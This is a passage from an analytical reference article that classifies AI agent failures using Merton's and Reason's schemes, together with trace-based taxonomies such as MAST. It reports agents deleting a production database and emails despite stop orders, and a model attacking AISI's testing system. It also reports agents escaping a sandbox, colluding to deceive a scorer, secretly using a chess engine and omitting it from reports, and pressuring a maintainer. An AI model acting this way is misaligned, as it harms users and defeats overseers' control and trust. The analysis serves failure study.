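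Prisma then emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date set of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations did not include them. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse, but this one stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done.

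Antipov's headline attributes the loss to the agent confusing the live database with a test one. The facts are also consistent with the agent misunderstanding the command. It may have known that the address was that of the live database but not known, or not considered, that Prisma would empty any database it was given as a shadow.

Under the human-error scheme, the most likely label is a rule-based mistake. The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests that it only compares things, and an agent could reasonably follow the rule that comparisons are safe to run on live data. The rule is a good one, but it fails when the command has to empty a database to make the comparison. If the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to use a temporary database and then put the wrong address in the call, the label would be a slip. Violation is a poor fit because the developer had allowed the agent to run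 commands and Antipov mentions no rule against this one.

Merton's scheme would class this failure as either error or ignorance, depending on whether the model had learned in training how a shadow database works. A model that can write Prisma commands was probably trained on Prisma's documentation, and the word "shadow" was in the option it filled in, so error seems somewhat more likely. An engineer could test this by asking the same model, in a fresh session, what Prisma does to a shadow database. A correct answer would count against ignorance, though it wouldn't prove that the model had used that knowledge at the time.

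### An inbox and a lost instruction

The incident closest to a lapse happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to an agent running on the open-source platform OpenClaw. As Willison quotes her, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

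The agent then began to delete emails. Over three minutes, Yue sent messages such as "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported that she had to use the computer it was running on to stop it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

The screenshots and Yue's description make the deletions and the ignored messages fairly certain, but the cause is less certain. Someone suggested to her that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had removed all the instructions like that she could find, might have missed one, and had not yet worked this part out.

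If compaction removed the instruction and the agent acted because it was missing, the failure was a lapse. If the agent was following a leftover instruction to be proactive, the failure was closer to a rule-based mistake. The harness's summary would show whether compaction removed the instruction, but not whether its absence caused the agent to act. In the compaction experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, which used almost the same request, some agents deleted emails even after the researchers had repeated the instruction.

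The incident could also be classified as a violation. The agent later said that it had "violated" Yue's instruction and wrote itself a rule against bulk email operations without approval. But Yue had complained by then, so the agent could have learned of the instruction again from her. Public registers also disagree, as the AI Incident Database repeats Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule, which implies that it still had the rule.

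The agent's failure to stop should be classified separately, because compaction of the earlier conversation can't explain why it didn't act on new messages. Some harnesses deliver a user's message only after the agent has finished its current task. If this one did, the model hadn't read the messages, and the fault was in the harness. If the model had read them and kept deleting, violation becomes a much more plausible label for that part of the run.

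Merton's scheme fits the incident less well because it has no category for forgetting. The nearest source is ignorance. Immediacy of interest is also plausible, because the agent's commands included notes to itself to "nuke" the remaining old emails and to keep looping until it had cleared everything old, which suggest a narrow focus on emptying the inbox.

### Cheating on a test that no model could pass

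All three deletions might have been honest errors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case of deliberate rule-breaking from its own tests. To measure how well models can hack, the institute hides a string of characters in a simulated environment and asks the model to find it. Each task has rules and a limit on what the model may attack.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute once set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into the institute's own testing system. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI admits its own error in this first-hand report, so there is little reason to doubt the facts.

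Under the human-error scheme, this looks like a situational violation, because the model, like Reason's railway shunters, could not do its job within the rules. It could also be classed as a mistake about where the limits were. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is explicitly forbidden or out of scope, and says the word does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. An investigator would choose between the labels by checking whether the model's reasoning identified the testing system as off limits.

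Merton's list covers unforeseen consequences, so it has no heading for the attack itself, because the model chose to try to get into the testing system as a means to its goal. The alert probably was unforeseen, and immediacy of interest would explain it well if the model was thinking only about the hidden string. Merton's scheme therefore applies to the alert, while Reason's applies to the rule-breaking in the same run.

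*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from an offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

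Violation seems an even better fit here, since an agent that gets past a barrier has at least encountered it. But a barrier isn't the same as a rule, and an agent in a hacking test might see the barrier as part of the puzzle.

### What a cheating rate counts

Other tests measure how often agents behave like this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives 20 models ordinary tasks that they could finish by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal reports the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

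The margins are wide, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but they are far too narrow to explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone can't explain it either. The models must differ in some way, but we can't tell from the rates whether the worst ones break rules they recognise or fail to recognise the rules.

Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. An agent that tampers with a scorer usually knows that it isn't doing the task, so the label is probably "violation" if a rule forbids tampering. An agent that defeats the purpose of its goal may have made an ordinary mistake, or may have thought only of the goal. When an agent crosses a boundary, the label depends on whether it knew where the boundary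 was.

One of Gray Swan's examples could fall under several headings, depending on what the agent knew and intended. The agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. If it never checked whether anyone needed the file, the deletion fits Merton's immediacy of interest, and Reason would call it a mistake. If it saw that the other team was using the file and knew that a rule protected it, the deletion was a violation. The missing report could be a lapse, if the agent had planned to write one, or an attempt to hide the deletion. A single cheating rate would combine all of these possibilities.

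### When cheating is a violation

Some apparent cheating stops once the rule is clear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on "your ability" to play chess against a strong program. Astra secretly used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In five further attempts, Astra didn't use the engine, and lost.

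Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. On that reading, Astra committed no violation in the first 20 games, because it did not know of a rule against using the engine. Astra did not mention the engine in its final reports, which counts somewhat against this reading, but a player who thinks something is allowed may see no reason to mention it.

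Models sometimes cheat even when the rules clearly forbid it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no warning about cheating, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and said that cheating would mean automatic failure.

The experiment can't establish that the 8.5% were violations and the rest misunderstandings, because the strictest instructions both explained the rule and threatened a penalty. Some agents may have understood the rule all along and stopped because of the penalty. The 8.5% are still more likely to be violations than the rest, since those agents had been given an explicit rule. For four of the models, the warnings increased cheating.

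Agents can also pick up a wrong idea of the rules from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's submission. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. These agents had some reason to think cheating was allowed, so they may have made a rule-based mistake.

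But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Vaid changed only the label, so these agents saw the same example with clear evidence that it was unacceptable. Violation explains their behaviour better than misunderstanding does.

The reasoning trace sometimes shows whether an agent broke a rule deliberately. The Decoder describes examples from AISI's tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. As far as a trace can show, these are violations. The cheating by Ozer and Nti's programming agents also fits this category, since most of them described the conflict in their reasoning before they cheated.

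In many other runs, AISI found no reasoning about the cheating. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. An investigator who labels all of these runs as violations is assuming that the models decided to break the rules, which the traces don't show.

Cheating can therefore have several causes. It is a violation if the agent had the rule in its context window, recognised that the rule applied and broke it anyway. If the agent misread the rule or did not know where the boundary was, it made a mistake. When the trace does not show which occurred, "violation or mistake" is a more accurate entry than either label alone.

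Merton's scheme has no place for the first kind of cheating, because the agent foresees what it is doing. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* reports that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less in chess and noughts and crosses when they had a workable honest option, which suggests that they were mainly trying to win. This motive resembles Merton's immediacy of interest, but that category requires the motive to explain why the agent overlooked some further result, such as a security alert or another team's missing file, and not just why it cheated.

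### Merton categories without a case

No real incident here clearly belongs under basic values. The closest involved an OpenClaw agent known as MJ Rathbun. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected the agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to change his mind (Anthropic, 2026). Basic values might apply if the agent had been acting on a principle, such as that projects should judge code only by its quality. But Anthropic's description suggests that the agent wanted its code accepted, which points to an interest. Either way, the agent was using harm to the maintainer to put pressure on him, so the harm was hardly unanticipated.

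None of these incidents fits Merton's category of chance either. The PocketOS deletion needed several unlucky conditions at once, including a powerful token in an ordinary file and an API with no delay. But somebody could have discovered each condition in advance, which rules out chance in his sense. The category of self-defeating prediction is also empty, because none of these failures involved a forecast that changed the agent's behaviour.

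The human-error scheme also has a gap, since the incidents include no confirmed example of a slip. This may be because slips are reported less often than other failures. A wrong value in a tool call, for example, often produces only an error message, which is unlikely to make the news.

| Incident | Merton: likeliest label, then rival | Human-error scheme: likeliest label, then rival | Fact that would decide |
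|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Error; ignorance or immediacy of interest | Knowledge-based mistake; violation | What the model wrote about the volume and its rules before the request |
| Live database used as a shadow, July 2026 | Error; ignorance | Rule-based mistake; slip | Whether the model knew that Prisma would empty the database, and which address it meant to use |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026: deleting without approval | Ignorance; immediacy of interest | Lapse; violation or rule-based mistake | Whether the summary kept the instruction to wait, and whether another instruction said to be proactive |
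| Yue's inbox: carrying on after "stop" | Ignorance; immediacy of interest | Violation, if the model had read the messages; otherwise a fault in the harness | When the messages reached the model |
| Attack on AISI's testing system | None for the attack; immediacy of interest for the alert | Violation; mistake about the limits | Whether the reasoning recognised that the system was off limits |
| Shared build cache in Gray Swan's test | Immediacy of interest; ignorance | Mistake; violation | Whether the agent knew that another team was using the file and that a rule protected it |

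## Which scheme separates failures that need different repairs?

An engineer with several hundred failed runs cannot repair them one at a time, and so wants categories in which one repair prevents most of the failures. A category that mixes failures that need different repairs is little use for this, even if every label in it is correct.

Researchers have derived many failure categories from agent traces. Albayaydh and colleagues counted more than sixty error categories named in 27 papers on agents. The main trace-based schemes start from what agents do rather than from Merton or Reason, so fitting their categories into the two older schemes is a reasonable test of both.

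### How researchers build categories from traces

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known example, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). MAST covers systems in which several agents with different roles work on one task. In one such system, ChatDev, agents playing a chief executive, a programmer and a reviewer write software together.

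Six experts read about 150 traces without a predefined list of categories. They wrote down what went wrong, compared their notes, and merged or split categories until new traces produced no new categories. A language model then used the finished list to label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems.

The list has 14 failure modes in three groups. System design issues, such as agents that don't know when to stop, account for 44.2% of the labels. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%, and poor checking of the finished work for 23.5%.

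One run can have several labels. A user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, but it wrote one that accepts coordinates. MAST classes this as disobeying the task specification. The reviewing agent had checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess, so the run also counts as incomplete verification. In another system, a supervising agent kept trying to log in with the wrong kind of username. The agent in charge of the phone app had the right format but didn't send it, and the supervisor didn't request it.

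*TRAIL* has a wider scope than MAST. Its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces and sorted them into three groups: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The last group includes expired logins, limits on how often a program may call a service, and tools with wrong descriptions. MAST has no categories for these, and *TRAIL* criticises it for covering only reasoning and coordination.

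One of *TRAIL*'s examples is a clear slip. The agent wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. *TRAIL* classifies this as a "tool selection error", a category that would also cover an agent that deliberately chose an unsuitable tool. Checking the call against the plan would catch the slip but not the bad choice, which needs a better description of the tools.

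Song, Su and colleagues (2025) chose the categories in *Aegis* with repairs in mind. They object to giving a whole task a label such as "incorrect information retrieval", because the agent may have misread a tool's response, never fetched the data or misunderstood the task. So they split each task into small steps and labelled the earliest failed step that affected the result. For example, they separate judging whether an airline's rules allow a flight change from making the change, because failures in the two steps need different repairs.

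Their main division is between exploration failures, in which the agent doesn't gather the information it needs, and exploitation failures, in which it has the information and misuses it. This is close to Merton's distinction between ignorance and error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "insufficient context", when essential information is missing from the model's input, and "context miss", when the agent overlooks information in its history. It also has a category for actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, which is nearly the definition of a slip.

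Wang and colleagues started from public incidents instead of traces. They split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, separating cases where nobody could intervene in time from cases where an intervention or handover failed. The first kind calls for an earlier warning, and the second for controls that work. They also found that the same model can fail differently on the same task when deployments give the user different chances to step in.

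### MAST's failure modes in the two older schemes

The mapping below is this reference's own, not a finding by Cemri and colleagues. It classifies each failure mode by its definition because the published shares don't come with a trace for every label. It treats the agent that acted as the actor and assumes the act was not deliberate. "Neither" means the fault lies in how the system was built, or in an exchange between agents that no single agent's error explains.

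| MAST failure mode | Share | Merton | Human-error scheme | Reason or main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Error | Rule-based mistake | The requirement was in the instructions; a violation if the agent broke it knowingly |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Error | Rule-based mistake | The same doubt applies |
| Repeats a finished step | 15.7% | Error | Lapse | The agent seems to lose its place; a rule-based mistake if it decided to try again |
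| Loses conversation history | 2.8% | Ignorance | Lapse | Merton has no heading for forgetting |
| Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% | Neither | Neither | MAST treats this as a design issue; ignorance if the agent simply lacked the condition |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Neither | Neither | The exchange restarts, often with no decision by any agent to blame |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Ignorance | Knowledge-based mistake | The agent lacks a fact; error if it should have known to ask |
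| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Error | Lapse | The agent seems to lose its goal; a slip if a familiar routine took over |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | Neither | Neither | One agent has the fact and another needs it |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Error | Knowledge-based mistake | The agent had the information and planned without it |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Error | Slip | A mistake or violation if the written reasoning was not the real plan |
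| Stops too early | 6.2% | Error | Rule-based mistake | The agent wrongly judges that the work is finished; immediacy if it cared only about finishing |
| Checks the result partly or not at all | 8.2% | Error | Rule-based mistake | The usual check is too weak; a lapse if the agent forgot it |
| Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% | Error | Rule-based mistake | Knowledge-based if the agent had to invent the check |

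The totals are very uneven for Merton and somewhat more even for the human-error scheme.

| Merton | Share | Human-error scheme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 75.0% | Mistake | 45.5% (36.8% rule-based, 8.7% knowledge-based) |
| Ignorance | 9.6% | Lapse | 25.9% |
| Other sources | 0% | Slip | 13.2% |
| | | Violation | 0% |
| Neither scheme | 15.5% | Neither scheme | 15.5% |

Three quarters of MAST's labels fall into Merton's single category of error. The human-error scheme divides these labels into mistakes (38.7% of all labels), lapses (23.1%) and slips (13.2%).

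Agents may still break rules on purpose or fixate on one result, despite the zeros for violation and immediacy of interest. Those categories depend on what an agent knew or considered, whereas MAST's definitions describe what it did. If every breach of a task or role specification were deliberate, violations would make up 13.3% of failures. If agents stopped early and skipped checks only because they were intent on finishing, immediacy would make up 14.4%, and Merton's category of error would fall only to 60.6%.

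The human-error totals are less stable, because reclassifying one doubtful row can change them considerably. If the agents that repeated finished steps were following a rule to try again after a failure, lapses would fall from 25.9% to 10.2% and mistakes would rise to 61.2%. The scheme would still separate the slips, but mistakes would be about as broad a category as Merton's "error" under the previous assumption.

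The share of slips may also be too high. MAST's labels come mostly from a language model that read the agents' reasoning and judged whether their actions matched it. In Wang's poker study, a program that made a similar comparison reported many slips that had never happened. A program that interpreted the reasoning more accurately would make fewer such errors, but it would still face the difficulty of matching reasoning to actions.

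The frequencies also depend on which runs the researchers collected. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the three groups' shares in an earlier version of MAST as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, so the share for misalignment between agents has since fallen by more than four percentage points. The runs also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The mapping is therefore better evidence of how the schemes divide a list of failures than of how often each failure occurs in today's agents.

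### Failures that belong to neither scheme

The 15.5% of failures that fit neither scheme are mostly cases where agents don't know when to stop. If nobody gave them a stopping condition, they had no rule to forget or misapply. Merton's category of ignorance could cover the agents' side of these cases, and moving them there would raise ignorance to 22.0% and reduce the remainder to about 3%. But classifying them as ignorance would direct attention to what the agent didn't know, when the repair is for a designer to write a stopping condition.

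The share of design problems may well be larger. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures between agents with private memories, points out that three of MAST's modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) can only arise when agents share one process. If these modes depend on how somebody set up the system, the share outside both schemes rises to about 34%. Reason's concept of latent failure would cover many of these failures, but the label would apply to the designer's decision, not to the agent's step.

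Few of the failure types in MAST require more than one agent. Its group for misalignment between agents includes acting against one's own reasoning and drifting away from the task, both of which an agent can do alone. Withholding information most clearly needs two parties, and it accounts for less than 1% of labels.

That may change as agents from different owners start to work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes failures with no counterpart in MAST, such as one agent never discovering another's capability. An engineer could repair that failure with a shared directory of what each agent can do, but classifying it as a slip or a mistake by either agent would not suggest that repair.

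### The repair each label suggests

Suppose the charity's agent has deleted the wrong spreadsheet twice, and the office manager wants to prevent a third deletion. Each human-error label suggests a different change.

| Label | Repair it suggests | What that repair would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Compare each call with the stated plan, or ask for confirmation before a deletion | A bad plan, because the call matches it |
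| Lapse | Store the instruction and put it back before the agent deletes anything | A rule that the agent can see and misapplies |
| Rule-based mistake | Correct the rule and state when it applies | A call that departs from the corrected rule |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Give the agent better information about its environment | A rule the agent breaks knowingly |
| Violation | Limit the agent's permissions, or remove the conflict that led it to break the rule | A harmful act that the rules and permissions allow |

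The wrong repair can make a failure worse. If the agent follows a rule that files with similar names are duplicates, storing a reminder of that rule would make it delete the wrong files more consistently.

Some of Merton's sources also point to repairs. An agent that fails through ignorance needs information. One that fails through immediacy of interest needs a prompt to consider other results, like the one Shayegani and colleagues tested. For basic values, the charity could rewrite the instruction that the agent treats as settling the matter. But a failure classified as "error" could need any of the repairs in the table, which is a serious weakness in a category that contains three quarters of MAST's labels.

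Experiments described earlier support some of these pairings. Chen's experiment supports using stored reminders for lapses, and Ozer and Nti's supports removing the conflict behind a violation. Wang's poker study suggests that a reminder is less effective when the agent already has the rule in view.

These experiments changed one thing at a time in tasks the researchers designed around one kind of failure, but an engineer with a mix of failed runs doesn't know in advance which kind each one is.

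### Missing information and misused information

*Aegis* tests Merton's distinction between ignorance and error on 142 failed runs from five kinds of work, including airline bookings and medical records. Song and colleagues changed the tools without changing the models. In the medical tasks, a tool returned only part of a patient's records by default, and agents often didn't realise this. The repaired tool showed how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved. In the file tasks, some agents lost track of which folder they were in, so the repaired tool showed the new location after every move.

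Agents that misused information needed different repairs. For agents comparing prices, the repaired tool returned the products already sorted. When agents had to follow an airline's rules, the repaired tool blocked forbidden changes and listed the reservations they could modify.

The sums below come from adding up the published counts for GPT-4.1 over 150 tasks.

| Kind of failure in *Aegis* | Before | After |
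|---|---|---|
| Did not find the information, or lost track of its location | 16 | 3 |
| Misused a tool's output | 14 | 6 |
| Broke or misapplied a rule of the domain | 4 | 4 |
| Did not follow the user's instruction | 7 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns or text | 12 | 8 |

Failures from missing information fell the most, so the distinction between ignorance and error is useful for choosing repairs. The failures that Merton would call error varied in how they responded. Offloading calculations worked fairly well, rule checks didn't reduce the total, and failures to follow the user's instructions increased.

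The increase happened partly because agents got further in their tasks. Once the airline and retail agents stopped making earlier errors, some of them got far enough to get the user's instruction wrong. In the medical tasks, all 10 failures to find information disappeared, but four runs then exceeded their limit because the agents gathered so much more data. Fixing one category of failure can therefore increase another, and an engineer who looks only at the second count would think the fix had done harm.

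Song and colleagues also ran a simple test that helps separate slips from mistakes. Agents had failed at operations such as averaging a list of times, so the researchers gave the model only the list and asked for the average. It consistently got the answer right. They concluded that the other text in the context window had distracted the model.

If the agent had planned to calculate the average and knew how, its failure in the full run is closer to a slip than to a knowledge-based mistake. Adding information would be the wrong repair, because the agent already had too much. An engineer can test other failures the same way, by giving the model only the step that failed. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the knowledge or the right rule.

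The test doesn't distinguish every case. The human-error scheme would normally call a misapplied rule a mistake, but the models could also apply the airline's rules correctly in isolation. Neither older scheme separates the two ways the agents got those rules wrong. Some attempted a change that the rules forbade, which the tool could block. Others refused a change that the rules allowed. Blocking can't correct a refusal, so these agents needed a hint before they decided.

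### Repairs that MAST's researchers tried

Cemri and colleagues tested repairs on ChatDev without changing its language model. On a small set of programming tasks, ChatDev originally succeeded 25.0% of the time. When they rewrote the agents' role instructions so that junior agents could no longer end a discussion early, success rose to 34.4%. When they instead changed the workflow so that the agents could not finish until the work passed a further check, it rose to 40.6%.

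The best repair also depended on the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, a prompt with a section on checking the answer raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a programmer and a checker raised it only to 85.50%. With GPT-4o, the two changes worked about equally well.

These results show that better system design can prevent failures without a better model, but they provide little evidence about whether the 14 labels are useful. The ChatDev changes affected several failure modes at once, including disobeyed roles, early stopping and weak checks. The strategies Cemri and colleagues suggest for the three groups of failures also overlap, and each group's strategies include some form of checking. If one extra check is the best repair for most of MAST's failures, an engineer doesn't need to separate them so finely.

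### Targeted repair against another attempt

Language models don't produce the same text every time, so an agent that failed may succeed on a second run even if the repair did nothing. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of the repair from the effect of rerunning the agent.

They gave 200 web tasks to three systems of agents and kept 536 failed runs, with every response from the model and the tools recorded. To test a repair, they restarted the system, replayed the recorded responses up to a chosen step, inserted the repair, and let the agents continue live. Everything the agents had seen before the repair was therefore the same as in the failed run.

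Luan and colleagues reduced MAST to four symptoms, and an AI judge checked for them after each step. The symptom it identified determined the repair instruction. An agent that had broken a constraint was told which one and instructed to find an alternative that complied. An agent that was repeating itself was told to take an action that made progress. An agent that had ignored a problem, such as a failed tool call, had to resolve it before continuing, and one whose plan, action and result disagreed had to reconcile them.

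| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Repair at the step the judge found suspicious, matched to the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |
| Start again with no guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Ask the agents to reflect on their failed answer, then start again | 3 | 4.29% |
| Have another agent criticise the failed answer, then start again | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a random step, without a symptom | 1 | 3.73% |
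| Intervene at the last step, without a symptom | 1 | 1.31% |

One targeted repair fixed about three times as many failures as up to three fresh starts, and it fixed the most in each of the three systems. Reflection and criticism did worse than starting again without advice. Both worked from the final answer, so the agents learned that something might be wrong but not which step had caused it. Merton's category of "error" is about as general as this advice.

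The four symptoms fit the human-error scheme fairly well. By the mapping above, a broken constraint is a rule-based mistake, repetition is a lapse, and a mismatch between plan and action is a slip. Human annotators chose one of these three as the main symptom in 333 of the 536 failures, or 62%. Luan and colleagues used three different instructions for these failures, all of which Merton would class as error.

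The successful method chose both where to intervene and what to say, and the researchers caution that they can't attribute the gain to either one alone. The result therefore doesn't yet show that the instructions had to differ, since any sensible instruction might have worked at the right step. Repeating the experiment with the labels shuffled would test this, so that an agent that was repeating itself, for example, received the instruction for a broken constraint. If shuffling made no difference, the gain would come from choosing the right step, and the label would be unnecessary.

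The study does show that success after a restart is weak evidence that a fault was repaired. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and restarted each one three times. More than half of the restarts failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. An engineer who changes an instruction and sees the next run succeed could easily credit the change for a success that was due to chance.

A grader can accept an answer even when the original failure remains. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but the web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the data. Agents that started over answered 30%, which was correct, but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. Agents that reflected or received criticism said they couldn't determine the rate. The automatic grader accepted the guess and rejected the honest answers, although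 none of the agents had found the missing data.

Nearly 80% of the failures also persisted after the targeted repair. All of these runs used one model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, and a stronger model might make better use of the instructions. But some failures may have had causes that no instruction could remove, such as a web page that never loads the necessary information.

### Location and mechanism in one production system

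*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies the failures that tests missed in one working system over eight weeks. The system was a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collected notes, wrote summaries and sent them to its owner. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic check still reported that the system was healthy.

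Such incidents would rarely appear in MAST, because its traces come from test tasks that an agent visibly gets wrong. In Wu's system, no task appeared to have failed, and a person reading the output found about 70% of the problems.

Wu first classified the incidents by the job or file in which they occurred, but abandoned this draft because the same fault kept appearing in unrelated jobs. For example, a program might assume that the third line of a model's answer was always the title, and print the wrong text whenever the model left out a line. These cases were scattered across the job categories, which didn't show where the next one would appear. Grouping them by mechanism meant that one automatic search could check the whole system for the same assumption.

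| Wu's class | Incidents | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| The environment behaves differently from what the code expects | 1 | Test on the machine that will run the code |
| The design rests on a false assumption | 4 | Check the assumption against the live system |
| An error message disappears or loses its cause on the way | 5 | Preserve the original cause at every stage |
| A model turns faulty input into a believable story | 4 | Keep error messages out of the model's input |
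| Somebody omits an operating step, or a diagnostic tool gives false reassurance | 8 | Compare what should be running with what is running |

The label on the agent's own step can mislead. In a job that wrote nightly summaries, a malformed character in a web page caused a request to fail. A logging fault then put the error messages where the summaries of the owner's notes should have been. The model read the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, which the system sent to the owner as an ordinary report.

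Merton might call the model's step an error of inference, and under the human-error scheme it would be a knowledge-based mistake. Either label suggests giving the model better information or telling it not to invent things. Wu added such an instruction, but the repair that mattered most was changing the logging code to send error messages to a separate channel. That change fixed a problem much earlier in the chain of events that ended with the model's conclusion.

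Wu therefore divides each incident into a trigger that starts it, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. Here the malformed character was the trigger and the logging fault was the amplifier. New triggers will always arise, so repairing only the trigger leaves the system vulnerable to the next. This is close to Reason's account of latent failures and to Merton's warning that several factors act together. A single label for the agent's action would leave out at least two of Wu's three parts.

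The division also affected whether problems came back. Wu fixed a missing import (a line that makes a piece of code available to a program) in one place, and two days later an automatic tool introduced the same fault in eight others. Wu found that written rules helped but depended on people remembering them. Wu also built automatic searches for some faults, and none of those faults recurred during the study, though eight weeks is a short time to judge this.

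One of the incidents was a human lapse. Someone wrote, tested and registered a new daily job, but it never ran because nobody added it to the schedule. The usual repair for a lapse is a reminder, but Wu had a program compare the registered jobs with those actually running, so the repair no longer depended on anyone's memory.

Wu and Claude, which helped run the system, did all the classifying, and no independent person checked it. Classifying by mechanism also worked better than classifying by location partly because of the study's aim. Someone deciding which team should repair each job might prefer the discarded classification by location. The new classes also didn't help predict unfamiliar failures. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, while checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring.

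## Do different people give the same failure the same label?

Suppose the charity hires two engineers to classify its agent's failures, and one labels a trace a "slip" while the other labels the same trace a "mistake". The first engineer would add a check on tool calls, and the second would rewrite the agent's rules. If they disagree like this often, the charity's yearly count of slips depends partly on who read the traces.

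### How kappa works

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two people choose the same label, but it can be misleading. Say the engineers each read the same 100 failures, with these invented results:

| | Second engineer: slip | Second engineer: mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: slip | 10 | 10 |
| First engineer: mistake | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 failures out of 100. But each of them uses "mistake" 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if they assigned labels at random in those proportions. Both would say "mistake" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "slip" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% by chance alone. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

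kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If the engineers had used each label half the time and still agreed on 80 failures, the agreement expected by chance would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, kappa values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are related measures for larger groups. There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable score. Ergai (2013) explains in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* that 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, while Krippendorff asks for 0.80 and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

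### HFACS, the aviation scheme

Much of the evidence on how well people apply the human-error categories comes from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Wiegmann and Shappell built on Reason's work. Its 19 categories are grouped into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts (such as fatigue or bad lighting), and unsafe acts.

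Only the unsafe acts in HFACS correspond to slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Skill-based errors cover slips and lapses, and decision errors cover both rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. Perceptual errors occur when someone misjudges what they see or hear, for example at night. HFACS also divides violations into routine ones, which managers tolerate, and exceptional ones, which they don't.

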